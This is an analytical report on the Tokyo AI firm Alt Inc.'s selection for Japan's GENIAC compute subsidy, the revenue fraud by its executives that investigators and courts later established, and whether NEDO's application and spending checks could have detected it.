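# Alt Inc.'s GENIAC Award and the Vetting of Japan's Public AI Subsidies

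## The GENIAC programme and what Alt was selected to do

Alt Inc. was a Tokyo artificial intelligence company whose main product, AI GIJIROKU, transcribes meetings and writes up the minutes. Kazutaka Yonekura founded it in November 2014. Its long-term aim was to build what it called personal AI, a digital clone of a specific person, trained on that person's emails, social media posts and other records, that would take over the dull part of their work. The company also built its own Japanese language models, starting with LHTM in September 2021, and listed on the Growth Market of the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 11 October 2024. According to its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2025), Alt had sales of 6.06 billion yen in 2024, 88 per cent of them from AI GIJIROKU, and employed 23 people, with another 106 working on contract. Investigators found in 2025 that most of its reported sales were fictitious,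 so Alt's accounts reliably show what it told the market but are poor evidence of how the business was doing.

The day before Alt's listing, the Japanese government announced public support for the company. The support came from GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, a programme that helps developers in Japan pay for the computing power they need to train generative AI models. METI, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, sets the policy. NEDO, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, is an agency under METI that makes the awards and pays the subsidies. According to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), the programme began in February 2024, and its first development period ran until August that year. The second cycle, which included Alt, ran from October 2024 to April 2025, and the third from August 2025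 to March 2026. The fourth cycle's 16 projects followed in June 2026.

### Why Japan subsidises computing power

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt to particular jobs, and training one takes many hours on specialised chips called GPUs. METI set out its case for paying for those hours in a September slide deck, *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (2024). Japan's largest public AI computer, ABCI, offered 0.8 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), shared among about 3,000 users. METI estimated that the developers of the world's leading models had used more than ten times that capacity. It believed Japan had startups willing and able to build models, but that they struggled to get machines and data. Usage fees were also rising, which Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide 8.4 B. Yen in Aid for Generative AI Development* (2024) attributed to growing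 competition in AI development when METI announced the first awards.

There is also a worry about the balance of payments. Japan pays foreign firms more for cloud services, streaming, online advertising and other digital services than it earns from abroad. METI put this "digital deficit" at 5.4 trillion yen for 2023, half a trillion more than the year before, and it will widen if Japanese companies end up renting all their AI from abroad as well. Part of the GENIAC subsidy also leaves the country straight away, because the cloud providers METI lined up for the first two cycles were Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but the bet is that the know-how will stay in Japan.

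In an April 2024 survey notice, *競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発に係る事前調査について*, METI argued that generative AI was too new for anyone to identify the right models or teams in advance. The ministry would invite ideas widely and then narrow the field, an approach that depends heavily on the reviewers.

### How the money reaches a company

GENIAC's funding comes from NEDO's research programme for "post-5G" communication systems, because METI counts generative AI as a killer application for those systems. In the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023, the government set aside 29 billion yen in the programme's fund to speed up AI development. AI inside (2024), a document-processing company selected in the same round as Alt, announced its award under the post-5G project's name and mentioned "competitive generative AI" only as a sub-theme numbered g3.

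A company receives the subsidy in three steps. The first is selection (*saitaku*), the announcement that its proposal has won. No money is paid at that point. The second is the grant decision (*kofu kettei*), NEDO's formal commitment to subsidise the project's eligible costs. The third is payment, which depends on how much the company spends, because the subsidy covers a share of those costs. After the grant decision, the company still has to sign a contract with a cloud provider and incur costs.

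For the third cycle, METI told prospective applicants in its notice *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について* that only contracts signed after the grant decision would count towards the subsidy. A startup that booked GPUs on the day of its selection, before that decision, would have had to pay for them without the subsidy.

### The terms of the July 2024 call

Alt applied to a call that ran from 16 July to 23 August 2024. METI set the subsidy at two thirds of eligible costs for smaller firms and startups and one half for large firms. NEDO offered the same rates in its 2026 call, with no ceiling on the budget of a single project. The programme's initial terms had been more generous.

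| Call | Smaller firms and startups | Large firms | Eligible costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (first cycle) | Fixed amount | 1/2 | Cloud fees |
| February 2024 (first cycle, extra call) | 2/3 | 1/2 | Cloud fees |
| July 2024 (second cycle) | 2/3 | 1/2 | Cloud fees and outsourced data preparation |
| Spring 2025 (third cycle, as planned) | 2/3 | 1/2 | Cloud fees and outsourced data preparation |

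The "fixed amount" in the first row meant that recipients could use the machines, in Jiji Press's words, "virtually for free". Smaller firms did not have to pay part of the eligible costs themselves (their "own share") until the extra call of February 2024. From then on, NEDO had a new reason to consider a startup's finances as well as its engineers.

Suppose a startup has eligible costs of 300 million yen. NEDO pays two-thirds, or 200 million, and the company pays the other 100 million. A large company with the same costs would receive half, or 150 million. If the startup also spends 50 million yen on its own engineers' wages, which are not an eligible cost, NEDO still pays 200 million and the company's total spending rises to 150 million. A company therefore needs at least enough money to cover its share of the eligible costs, and it will usually spend more.

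What counted as eligible was narrow. In April 2024 METI was planning to cover computing fees only. By July it had added data preparation, provided the company bought that work from outside, as the annex to the call, METI's *計算リソースについて* (2024), makes clear. Computing fees could cover three kinds of work:

- developing a foundation model, which every applicant had to include. This could mean training from scratch, further pre-training of an existing model from any country, or fine-tuning a Japanese one;
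- building the tools and interfaces through which outsiders would use the model;
- running the model for outside users in a trial, as long as they used it free of charge.

Every applicant also had to negotiate its own deal with a computing provider and describe it in the application, with quantities, dates and prices. Applicants could allow for future exchange-rate changes in the amount they requested if they stated their assumption. A company could also ask for GPUs that METI would secure in bulk, which METI expected to come from Amazon Web Services. These came in servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, up to 100 servers per project, and the number had to stay the same for the full six months. The company owed the fee for the whole period whether or not it used the servers, so an auditor could use the cloud invoice to confirm what the company had reserved but not what it had run.

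### What Alt proposed

METI's *計算資源の提供支援事業 第2期 採択事業者一覧* lists the 20 lead companies and institutions selected in the second cycle. They include large groups such as Ricoh and Woven by Toyota, a national marine research agency and many startups. The list gives a theme for each but no award amounts. METI had said it would favour practical use in this round, and most of the themes name an industry or a kind of data, such as anime, pharmacy work, self-driving cars, regional climate or business forms. Alt's theme is broader and more ambitious than most. It proposes research on Japanese language processing "of the world's highest performance", with personal AI as the goal.

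Alt gave more detail in a press release, *オルツ、経済産業省およびNEDOによる国内生成AIの開発力強化プロジェクト「GENIAC」に採択* (2024). The company wanted to use personal AI to make up for the labour of 50 million people by 2030. A personal AI clone has to gather information and answer immediately about things not covered in its training, so Alt emphasised retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Alt planned to build a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and to expand its RAG data. It would also prepare data for "instruction pre-training", which mixes worked questions and answers into the early stage of training. The target was to match or beat the answer accuracy of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

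This was a big step for Alt. The newest model in its annual report, LHTM-OPT2 of October 2024, belongs to a class the company defined as having 10 billion parameters or fewer. The report describes an older model, LHTM-2, only as "large". The target is also hard for outsiders to check, because Alt named no benchmark in its release. Nor did it state whether it would train a model from scratch or start from somebody else's, both of which the rules allowed.

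Ubitus, a cloud streaming company and another GENIAC winner, announced that it would build a tourism model on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, train it on 200 billion words of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and use 256 H100 chips for six months. That equals 32 of the eight-chip servers offered through METI, or around 1.1 million GPU-hours if the chips ran continuously. Alt published the cost of its computing but not the number of chips, so the two allotments cannot be compared directly.

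Alt filed the registration statement for its share offering, alt Inc.'s *有価証券届出書* (2024), on 5 September 2024, less than two weeks after the GENIAC call closed and while reviewers were still judging the applications. It expected to raise about 3.25 billion yen from new shares. METI and NEDO announced the selection on 10 October, and Alt listed the next day. Also on 11 October, alt Inc.'s *東京証券取引所グロース市場への上場に伴う当社決算情報等のお知らせ* (2024) forecast sales of 5.5 billion yen and a net loss of 2.8 billion yen for the year. The grant decision followed on 21 October. For about five weeks, Alt was seeking money from public investors while waiting to hear about a public subsidy. The dates alone do not show that either the listing decision or the subsidy decision relied on the other.

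### The money and the results

The only figure in Alt's press release is a total cost of about 790 million yen for GPU computing. The company would also receive a subsidy for building datasets. The wording suggests that the 790 million yen includes Alt's own share and is not the grant alone. Alt gave neither the subsidy rate nor the amount NEDO had committed. With 23 employees, it seems clearly eligible for the two-thirds rate. If that rate applied and the whole 790 million yen was eligible, NEDO would pay about 527 million yen and Alt about 263 million, excluding any data work. These amounts are estimates based on a published cost, not a reported award. The programme's 29 billion yen budget cannot be used to work out Alt's award, because it covers all of the programme's AI development support and projects differed greatly in size.

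By its own accounts, Alt began 2024 with 2.22 billion yen in cash and used 2.42 billion in its operations over the year. It kept going by raising 4.38 billion from issuing shares and 1.3 billion in long-term loans. Alt's own share of the project cost, 263 million yen, was about 6 per cent of the money from shares, but paying it would have been a real strain without the listing.

Alt Inc.'s *Earnings Report for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2024* (2025) shows no sign of GENIAC money. The income statement has no line for subsidies. Japanese firms commonly book such payments as non-operating income, and Alt's non-operating income totalled 2.2 million yen, of which about half a million was unlabelled. Either Alt had recognised no GENIAC money by the end of December, or it had deducted the money from its reported costs. The first explanation would be unremarkable, because less than three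 months of the project had passed.

The 2025 forecast in the same document is more suggestive. Alt forecast an operating loss of 2,499 million yen but an ordinary loss, which includes items such as interest and subsidies, of 1,932 million. It was counting on a net gain of about 567 million yen from outside its operations, after a net cost of 89 million the year before. A two-thirds subsidy on 790 million yen of computing, with some data work added and interest deducted, would come to about that much. The company gave no reason for the expected gain in its outlook, so this is a guess about what Alt was hoping for. The forecast also rested on fictitious sales, and it is not evidence that NEDO paid.

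Alt's last account of its technical work before the fraud came to light was its annual report of 27 March 2025, a few weeks before the cycle ended. In it, the company named two research efforts for 2024, using language models to automate GPU design and GENIAC, and reported 1.36 billion yen of research and development spending without dividing it between them. The report's table of the company's language models contains four, none linked to GENIAC and none listed at 70 billion parameters. Because the project was still running, this shows only that Alt had no finished GENIAC model to show its shareholders by then.

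## What investigators and courts found in Alt's accounts

Alt filed its annual report on 27 March 2025. In April, the Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission, Japan's market watchdog, searched locations connected with the company. Alt then appointed a third-party committee to examine whether it had overstated its revenue, and published the committee's report on 28 July. The committee put the overstatement at 11.9 billion yen over the four years to December 2024, about 86 per cent of the sales Alt reported in that period.

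### How the money went round

Alt used round-trip transactions, in which a company pays money out under one label and gets it back as apparent sales. The Japan Times (2025) described the advertising side of the circuit when prosecutors made their arrests, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *TSE Decision on Delisting, etc* (2025) covers the licence side. Put together, it ran like this:

1. Alt paid an advertising agency to promote AI GIJIROKU.
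2. The agency passed the money to a reseller, one of the firms Alt called its "sales partners".
3. The reseller paid the money to Alt as the price of AI GIJIROKU licences.
4. Alt booked the payment as revenue but never opened the user accounts that a real customer would have needed.

Suppose 100 million yen leaves Alt as advertising spending and returns through middlemen as sales. Alt's sales and advertising expense both rise by 100 million yen, so its profit stays the same. Its bank balance is also unchanged, minus whatever the middlemen keep. Only sales growth improves, which matters a great deal to people buying shares in a young software company. Alt's reported sales rose from 56 million yen in 2020 to 6.06 billion in 2024.

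Sales of this kind can never make a company profitable, and Alt reported a bigger loss every year. Its ordinary loss grew from 385 million yen in 2021 to 2.36 billion in 2024. In its annual report, Alt attributed the losses to heavy spending on advertising and research to win market share, an explanation many honest startups could also give. Alt was using up its cash, and its reported losses may be more accurate than its reported sales because the false revenue and false advertising costs roughly cancel out.

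Prosecutors found that Alt's former managers had paid agencies about 13.8 billion yen as advertising and recovered about 13.7 billion as fictitious sales, according to Nikkei figures relayed by 楊 (2026) in *日本環保新創驚爆騙局！前社長涉詐11億日圓遭逮捕，疑財報造假20年*. If so, less than 1 per cent of the money was not recovered. These are the best figures for the size of the circuit, but the article relaying them is a poor source. They are more plausible than its headline, which describes Alt as an environmental startup with 20 years of suspect accounts, although Yonekura founded it in 2014.

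Those sums are larger than the 11.1 billion yen of false sales that the same article reports for 2022 to 2024. Tax may explain part of the gap. Japanese companies normally exclude the 10 per cent consumption tax from recorded sales but collect it from customers, so sales of 11.1 billion yen would bring in payments of 12.2 billion. The payments may also cover a longer period, since the committee found false licence sales from around June 2021 to March 2025.

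### What the committee found

According to the exchange's summary, the committee found that overstatement accounted for roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the sales Alt reported from 2021 to 2024, and that executives helped record the fabricated licence sales. The missing user accounts are the most damaging detail, because a customer who pays for transcription software and never gets an account has received nothing. The payments are less damaging because an agency's money could return to its client through a reseller as a result of two separate, honest deals, however odd that looks.

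This also casts doubt on the 28,699 paying accounts that Alt reported to shareholders as a measure of progress at the end of 2024. Alt's team plan cost 327,800 yen a year for a minimum of ten accounts, or about 33,000 yen each. Any reader of the annual report could have divided the reported AI GIJIROKU sales by the reported accounts, which gives about 186,000 yen each, more than five times as much. Alt credited some of its growth to selling the service together with altBrain, its platform for building AI agents, and the gap would be easier to explain if Alt counted each subscription as a single account.

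Alt's sales were also very concentrated. In 2024, one reseller accounted for 54.2 per cent of them and another customer for 10.2 per cent. The contract with the largest reseller dates from 16 June 2021, the same month in which the committee says the false licence sales began, but the date alone does not show that this reseller took part.

The committee also found that Alt had falsified documents it gave the stock exchange during the listing examination, as The Japan Times (2025) reported in July. Alt had therefore falsified both its sales ledger and the evidence outsiders used to check it.

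### Insolvency, delisting and prosecution

Yonekura resigned as president on the day the report came out, and Yusuke Hioki, the chief financial officer, replaced him. Two days later, Alt applied to the Tokyo District Court for civil rehabilitation, a court-supervised procedure for restructuring an insolvent company. It owed about 2.4 billion yen and hoped to find a sponsor to take over its operations. In August, the court approved the start of the procedure, and Hioki stepped down at a shareholders' meeting in September. The rehabilitation plan became final on 30 January 2026, according to 楊. Creditors are to receive 31 per cent of what Alt owes them, or more if any money is left, and the company will then go into liquidation.

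The exchange announced on 30 July 2025 that it would delist Alt on 31 August. Its formal reason was that Alt had broken the written oath that came with its listing application by submitting financial statements in which most of the revenue from 2021 to 2023 was false.

In October, Tokyo prosecutors arrested Yonekura, Hioki and two other former executives on suspicion of violating the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, Japan's securities law. The case concerns two filings with the Kanto Local Finance Bureau, which receives companies' securities reports. The first, from September 2024, when Alt was preparing to list, overstated sales between January 2022 and June 2024 by about 8.4 billion yen. The second, the March 2025 annual report, overstated 2024 sales by about 4.9 billion yen.

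Those amounts were allegations at the time of the arrests, but the court has since confirmed them. On 25 May 2026 it convicted Katsuya Asai, a former executive officer, and Takayuki Ariizumi, who had run the treasury and accounting division. Jiji Press' *Ex-Execs of AI Developer Alt Found Guilty over Window-Dressing* (2026) reports that each man was sentenced to three years in prison, suspended for five years. The court also fined the company 300 million yen. Judge Shoji Miyata said Alt had "achieved a stock listing that should not have been approved". He suspended the sentences because the two men, though indispensable to the crime, had only been in a position to take instructions.

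Hioki's trial opened on 17 July 2026. Prosecutors named companies at the hearing that they said had taken part in the scheme, 倉沢 (2026) reported in *【詳報】｢オルツ粉飾事件｣元CFOの初公判で検察が明かした不正に加担した企業名と循環取引を指摘した監査法人名*. In September 倉沢 quoted Hioki describing Alt as an organisation where, if the president faced right, the staff did too. That may be accurate, but as a defendant Hioki has an interest in shifting blame to the president.

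On 8 December 2026, the Tokyo District Court sentenced Hioki to two years and six months in prison, Kyodo News (2026) reported in *オルツ粉飾、元ＣＦＯに実刑判決*. Prosecutors had asked for four years. His sentence is shorter than those of Asai and Ariizumi but harsher in practice, because the court did not suspend it.

Prosecutors have also indicted Yonekura. The May ruling describes him as conspiring with Asai, Ariizumi and Hioki, but it judged other defendants, and the charges against him remain unproven.

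### Why the totals differ

News coverage of the case gives at least four totals for the false sales, but they can be reconciled. The committee's total of 11.9 billion yen covers 2021 to 2024, while the court's total of about 11 billion covers a period starting in January 2022. Nikkei's figure of 11.1 billion for 2022 to 2024 is almost certainly a more exact version of the court's total. Subtracting it from the committee's total leaves about 0.8 billion yen for 2021.

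The 8.4 billion and 4.9 billion yen in the charges both include the first half of 2024, so their sum of 13.3 billion counts that half-year twice. If the true total for 2022 to 2024 is 11.1 billion, the false sales in that half-year were about 2.2 billion. That is a little under half of the 4.9 billion for all of 2024, which makes sense for a company whose reported sales were still rising.

The same subtraction gives a rough breakdown by year, set here against the sales in Alt's annual report.

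| Period | Reported sales (billion yen) | Fictitious sales (billion yen) | Fictitious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.96 | about 0.8 | about 84% |
| 2022 and 2023 | 6.78 | about 6.2 | about 91% |
| 2024 | 6.06 | about 4.9 | about 81% |
| All four years | 13.79 | about 11.9 | about 86% |

Only the 2024 amount comes directly from the charges and the ruling. The amounts for the earlier years are estimates that combine the committee's total with the prosecutors' and assume that both counted false sales the same way. Rounding matters most for 2021, where an error of 0.1 billion yen would change the share by ten percentage points. The estimate for 2022 and 2023 is slightly above the committee's range of 80 to 90 per cent, so it is probably a little high.

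### The false years and the GENIAC application

The GENIAC call that Alt answered closed on 23 August 2024. Alt's financial year ends in December, so its latest full-year accounts at that point were for 2023. The accounts for 2021, 2022 and 2023 were all false, so reviewers would have seen false figures whether they looked at one year or three. Interim figures would not have helped, because the September 2024 filing contained false figures up to the end of June. Reviewers would have had to go back to 2020, when Alt reported sales of 56 million yen, to find a year outside the committee's findings.

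The audit firm Shido audited Alt's accounts for 2022 and 2023, but not 2021. The accountants' professional body disciplined the firm in September 2026, according to 小島 (2026), *オルツ不正会計､見逃した監査法人シドーに懲戒処分*.

Alt gave the securities authorities false accounts in September, so the accounts it gave NEDO in August were probably false too. This is an inference, because neither the exchange's summary of the committee's report nor Jiji Press's account of the May verdict mentions GENIAC or NEDO, and the charges concern what Alt told investors.

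If Alt did submit the same figures, they would have misled reviewers most about its ability to pay. Alt reported sales of 4.11 billion yen for 2023. Without the estimated false sales, its sales for 2022 and 2023 totaled about 0.6 billion yen, or roughly 0.3 billion a year. Alt's estimated own share of its GENIAC computing costs was about 0.26 billion yen, which is small compared with the reported sales but nearly equal to a year of sales without the false ones. Alt could still pay its share with investors' money, so a careful reviewer would have asked about cash as well as sales.

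The false sales do not show that Alt misspent the subsidy, since a company can invent revenue and still spend all of its subsidy on GPUs. To check how Alt spent the money, an auditor would need the cloud invoices, the bills for data preparation and a record of what NEDO paid.

The timing is a reason to examine Alt's GENIAC spending. The false licence sales continued until about March 2025, so Alt was still circulating money during most of its GENIAC project, which began in October 2024. The data work deserves more attention than the cloud bill because Alt had to buy it from outside contractors, who can send money back as an advertising agency can. The charges include no allegation that this happened.

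## What the application rules required before and after the fraud

How far Alt's false accounts could mislead GENIAC's reviewers depended on which figures the reviewers asked for and how they used them. NEDO sets this out in the call for applications it publishes for each round. The relevant calls are those of February 2024, July 2024 (the one Alt answered), March 2025 and January 2026.

METI and NEDO published the March 2025 call on 14 March, two weeks before Alt filed its annual report, so it was not a reaction to the market watchdog's searches, which took place shortly before the call closed on 8 May. Of the four calls, NEDO wrote only the January 2026 one after the case was known. NEDO does not mention Alt in that call or explain any changes in wording, so a new clause there does not by itself show that NEDO was responding to the fraud.

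### The review in January 2026

The 2026 call was open from 27 January to 19 March, with a budget of about 10 billion yen. An application then went through three bodies, as METI and NEDO describe the procedure:

1. METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau carries out a first review of the proposal.
2. NEDO carries out a second review with a committee of outside experts from universities, research institutes and companies, planned for late April.
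3. NEDO's own contract and grant committee makes the final choice, planned for late May, using the experts' results and NEDO's internal standards.

That is about ten weeks from the deadline to the decision. In the two earlier calls, in February 2024 and March 2025, NEDO aimed to decide within 55 days. Alt's round took 48 days from the deadline to the announcement.

The published criteria are mostly about the model. Reviewers consider whether the idea is new by Japanese and international standards and could lead to a breakthrough. The applicant needs a numerical target, such as a benchmark score, that is ambitious for the funding requested. Reviewers also check that the schedule, dataset and computing estimate are realistic and that talks with a computing provider are well advanced.

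Reviewers then look at the team. Its engineers should have trained foundation models before and worked with large numbers of GPUs. Reviewers also consider what users think of the company's existing models and the results of any earlier GENIAC support. A company earns extra points for testing its model with users during the project, and more if it tests with an overseas company. It can also earn points for promising to raise wages.

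METI's first review and NEDO's second use the same criteria, except that NEDO also considers the size of the expected market and the plan for putting the model to use. None of the criteria concerns the applicant's accounts. Even the market criterion is about what the new model might earn, so a reviewer could score a whole proposal without checking the applicant's balance sheet.

NEDO has changed the technical criteria more than the financial tests. In February 2024, METI and NEDO gave particular weight to performance and openness, including the release of models, code and data. By January 2026, they wanted winners to share what they had learned in technical blogs or talks, as far as they could, but did not require them to release a model. This makes it easier for companies to protect trade secrets but gives outsiders less to test.

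The deliberations are private, and NEDO does not answer questions about them. In the 2026 call, it promises to publish the outside experts' names with the results and to tell rejected applicants its reasons. The February 2024 and March 2025 calls contain neither promise.

### Where the accounts come in

The financial requirements are part of the eligibility rules, which every applicant must meet before its score matters. An applicant needs a sufficient financial basis to raise its own share of the costs and a sound system for handling the project's accounts and paperwork. NEDO used almost identical wording in February 2024 and March 2025. The wording sets no minimum cash balance and no limit on losses, so officials have to judge what is sufficient. A fixed threshold would be hard to set for a programme meant to attract startups, many of which lose money for years.

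To support that judgement, a company submits its latest business report and three years of financial statements. The statements are a balance sheet, an income statement with a breakdown of selling and administrative expenses, and a statement of changes in equity. A company less than three years old submits what it has. The list does not include an auditor's report or a cash-flow statement, although a listed company would have published both.

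NEDO can ask for further financial documents during the review. In 2026, it added that it might also request an interview with the head of the company. If an applicant's finances warrant it, NEDO can now demand financial documents from the applicant's parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates, and from the project's contractors and research partners.

NEDO may not have introduced the interview as a safeguard against fraud. In NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／データエコシステムの構築等に関する研究開発（GENIAC）の公募要領」* (2026), the March call for a GENIAC scheme to build shared datasets, the purpose of the interview is to confirm that management is committed to the project. NEDO planned to interview every company it expected to select for "green transformation" funding, which supports cuts in carbon emissions. NEDO gave the same purpose in its May call for robotics projects, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）（補助）【GX】」の公募要領*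 (2026). The January call mentions the interview in the same sentence as the extra financial documents, so officials could still use it to ask about money.

The contract and grant committee may be the more important financial filter. In 2024 and 2025, NEDO published the committee's criteria, which included an "established" management base. The January 2026 call left out the criteria and referred only to standards set by NEDO, but the committee may well still apply the management-base criterion.

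### False documents and misused money

The clause on false applications in the February 2024 and March 2025 calls was a single sentence. Under it, NEDO could cancel the grant decision and demand the money back if it discovered false information or found that a company was receiving subsidies twice for the same thing.

The January 2026 clause is longer and harsher. NEDO can cancel all or part of the grant decision with effect from the start of the project, then demand repayment with a surcharge and, where necessary, a further charge for late payment. For example, if NEDO cancelled the whole grant of a startup with eligible costs of 300 million yen and a subsidy of 200 million, the startup would have to return the 200 million plus the surcharge, even if it had spent every yen on GPUs. It would then have paid the full 300 million in project costs itself.

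The new clause is narrower in one respect, though, because NEDO must also judge that the false information would harm the project or its commercialisation, which the older sentence did not require. An applicant that lied about its sales but trained its model as promised could argue that no harm followed. That argument would be weak if the company then collapsed, because a bankrupt developer could not commercialise its model.

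The harsher consequences may not be new either. NEDO bases the surcharge on the programme's grant rules, which winners in earlier rounds also had to follow, so it may have only started warning applicants about a penalty it could already impose.

All three calls also include sanctions for the misuse or improper receipt of public research money:

- the company must repay all or part of the money;
- NEDO can refuse it new contracts and subsidies for up to three years;
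- NEDO normally bars the researchers responsible from applying for one to five years, or for ten if they diverted money for private gain;
- NEDO informs other funding agencies, which may impose their own bans, and normally publishes the name of the offender.

"Improper receipt" is broad enough to cover a subsidy won with a false application, so NEDO had a way to recover the full amount well before anyone suspected Alt.

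### Checks on spending

NEDO examines a company's budget more closely after selection. In the 2024 and 2025 calls, it said it would go over the research and budget plans with each winner before making the grant decision. A company that wants to pass part of the project to a contractor or research partner must declare this in its grant application, and that part should normally account for less than half of the eligible costs.

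During the project, the company must follow the grant rules and NEDO's administrative manual, and it handles inspections and other paperwork through NEDO's online project management system. It also names a lead researcher responsible for running the project and filing its documents. METI's guidelines on research money require the company to have its own system for managing and auditing the funds. NEDO can demand a report on that system or visit to inspect it, and it can revise or stop a project partway through. NEDO also runs a hotline for reporting misuse.

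After the project ends, the company must report each year for five years on its progress towards commercialisation. If the work makes money, NEDO may ask the company to pay back some or all of the subsidy. These reports help NEDO see whether the subsidy led to a product, but they come too late to prevent misspending.

In 2026, NEDO also gave inspectors more to check by letting smaller firms claim consumables, general expenses, some travel for overseas trials and outsourced work other than data preparation. Large firms could still claim only computing fees and outsourced data preparation. A small contractor's bill for unspecified development work is much harder to confirm than a large provider's cloud bill, because an inspector has to establish that the work happened and was worth the price.

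The March 2026 dataset scheme goes further by paying a fixed amount for building a dataset, normally up to 1.5 billion yen per proposal, with no set share for the company. Companies therefore have less reason to keep costs down than when they must put in their own money. For robotics, NEDO limits the initial grant decision to 12 months and reviews longer projects after about a year to decide whether to continue them. A standard GENIAC project has usually ended by then.

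### The four calls compared

The July 2024 column below is inferred from the February 2024 and March 2025 calls. Their financial terms are so similar that Alt very probably faced the same ones, though some details could have differed.

| Clause | February 2024 | July 2024 (Alt's call) | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to fund own share, with sound accounting | Required | Probably required | Required | Required |
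| Financial statements | Three years | Probably three years | Three years, with changes in equity added | Three years, including consolidated accounts if they exist |
| Business reports | Three years | Probably three years | Three years in one passage, latest only in another | Latest only |
| Further financial documents | From the applicant | Probably from the applicant | From the applicant | Also from affiliates and project partners |
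| Interview with the company's head | Not mentioned | Probably not mentioned | Not mentioned | If needed |
| "Established" management base | Published criterion | Probably a published criterion | Published criterion | Not published |
| False application | Cancellation and repayment | Probably the same | Cancellation and repayment | Cancellation back to the start and repayment with a surcharge, if the project suffers |
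| Misuse of funds | Repayment and bans | Probably the same | Repayment and bans | Repayment and bans |

The main financial tests therefore predate the discovery of the fraud, and NEDO did not change them afterwards. In 2026 it added the interview, broader document requests and harsher wording on false applications. It also now reserves the right to attach conditions to a selection, for instance on how it pays a company's expenses, which could be useful when a promising team's finances look weak.

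NEDO repeated the false-document clause almost word for word in its dataset and robotics calls, which suggests that it is standard text and was not written for this programme alone. The clause may also have appeared elsewhere before GENIAC's main call. For example, NEDO ran another call under the same post-5G project from 9 July to 19 August 2025. If the clause dates from then, NEDO drafted it after the April searches but before Alt's third-party committee reported.

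### Testing the rules on Alt

If Alt gave NEDO the same false accounts it gave investors, the own-share test would have been a poor way to catch the fraud, because the round-trip transactions left Alt's reported cash roughly accurate. Alt began 2024 with more than eight times its estimated own share in the bank, so an official who passed it on that balance would have been right that it could pay its share. It was harder to judge whether Alt would still have money six months later, and the false sales would have made investors' continued support look much safer than it was.

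The three years of statements offered one clue to the fraud. Every call required a breakdown of selling and administrative expenses, which include advertising. Because Alt funded its false sales through advertising payments, the breakdown should have shown advertising expenses nearly as large as the company's sales in both 2022 and 2023. That would have been a reason to ask questions but not proof of fraud, because a startup can also spend heavily on real advertising.

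To find out more, an official would have had to request extra documents, which NEDO already had the power to do in February 2024. The most useful would have been evidence that Alt's largest customers were using AI GIJIROKU, since Alt never opened the user accounts for its false licences. Bank records showing where the resellers got their money would also have helped, although Alt may not have been able to supply them. But the rules did not oblige NEDO to ask, and officials with dozens of technical proposals to judge would have needed a reason to single out one company's customers.

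The broader clause NEDO introduced in 2026 would have made little difference. It covers affiliates and partners on the subsidised project, but Alt moved its money through advertising agencies and resellers. The clause would apply to an agency or reseller only if it also worked on the GENIAC project or belonged to Alt's group.

An interview might have helped if the interviewer had already had the advertising figures. An interview alone is a weak test of a company willing to give the stock exchange falsified documents. The technical reviewers also had a chance to detect the fraud, because they were supposed to consider what users thought of an applicant's existing models. They could have found a licence holder with no account by calling a few customers, but only if they chose the names themselves, since Alt had some real customers and could have supplied their names.

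A better question would probably have been which auditors an applicant had previously used and why they left, but no call lists this information among its required documents. According to 倉沢's report of the former chief financial officer's first hearing, prosecutors named an audit firm that had pointed out circular transactions. NEDO might have found that firm by asking about previous auditors. Officials could then have phoned the firm without needing to be better accountants than Shido, the auditor that missed the fraud, although an auditor's duty of confidentiality could have limited the answer.

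The spending checks would not have exposed the false accounts, because they cover different transactions. Alt's cloud invoices could be genuine even though most of its sales were invented. To check outsourced data preparation, an inspector would need to see the data as well as proof of payment.

The penalties for false documents are also unlikely to deter fraud like Alt's. Its executives had already risked prison by putting false figures in a securities filing, so a surcharge on a subsidy probably would not have worried them. Recovering the money is also harder once a company is insolvent. If NEDO had paid the estimated 527 million yen, demanded all of it back and ranked alongside Alt's ordinary creditors, the 31 per cent payout in the rehabilitation plan would have returned about 163 million yen. A surcharge would have increased NEDO's claim, but Alt would have had no more money to pay it.

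## Criticism of the vetting and the official response

Journalists have written far more about how Alt got onto the Tokyo Stock Exchange than about how it got into GENIAC. Five Japanese-language web searches for ministers' remarks, questions in the Diet (Japan's parliament), criticism of the vetting, and cancellation or repayment of the award turned up no named person who had criticised or defended the public support for Alt after the fraud came to light, and no official comment on that support. The searches did not directly cover the Diet's database of proceedings, NEDO's notices or the reports of the Board of Audit, which examines government spending, so those sources may contain a relevant question or audit finding.

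### Criticism of the listing

The business magazine Toyo Keizai has run a series on the case, *オルツの罪* ("The Sins of Alt"), about why nobody saw through a "simple" circular transaction. A headline from August 2025 lists the audit firm, the big venture capital funds, the securities firm and the exchange as having missed it, but not METI or NEDO. Another, from November 2025, raises the question of whether Japan's administrative penalties for false accounts are too low, since most stay at 6 million yen, about 0.1 per cent of the sales Alt reported for 2024. The court's criminal fine was 50 times as large, and Alt has appealed against it, 倉沢 reported in August 2026.

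*Window Dressing by Startup* (2025), a Japan News editorial published after prosecutors indicted Alt's former managers, also called for stronger oversight. It argued that Japan needs to nurture young companies for economic growth and that fraud of this kind gets in the way. A critic could easily extend this argument to subsidies, since GENIAC is one of the ways the government nurtures such companies. But the editorial bases its case on the false accounts, the listing and the delisting, so it should not be counted as criticism of the award.

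Other criticism concerns Alt's underwriter and auditors. 楊 relays press reports that Daiwa Securities was the lead underwriter, the firm that examines a company and then manages its share offering, and that people in the market doubted how strict its checks had been. The same article repeats a question from Toyo Keizai about what Alt's statutory auditors, the officers who oversee a Japanese company's directors, had been doing. Neither criticism is a finding of fault, and both come second-hand from a source that gets basic facts about Alt wrong.

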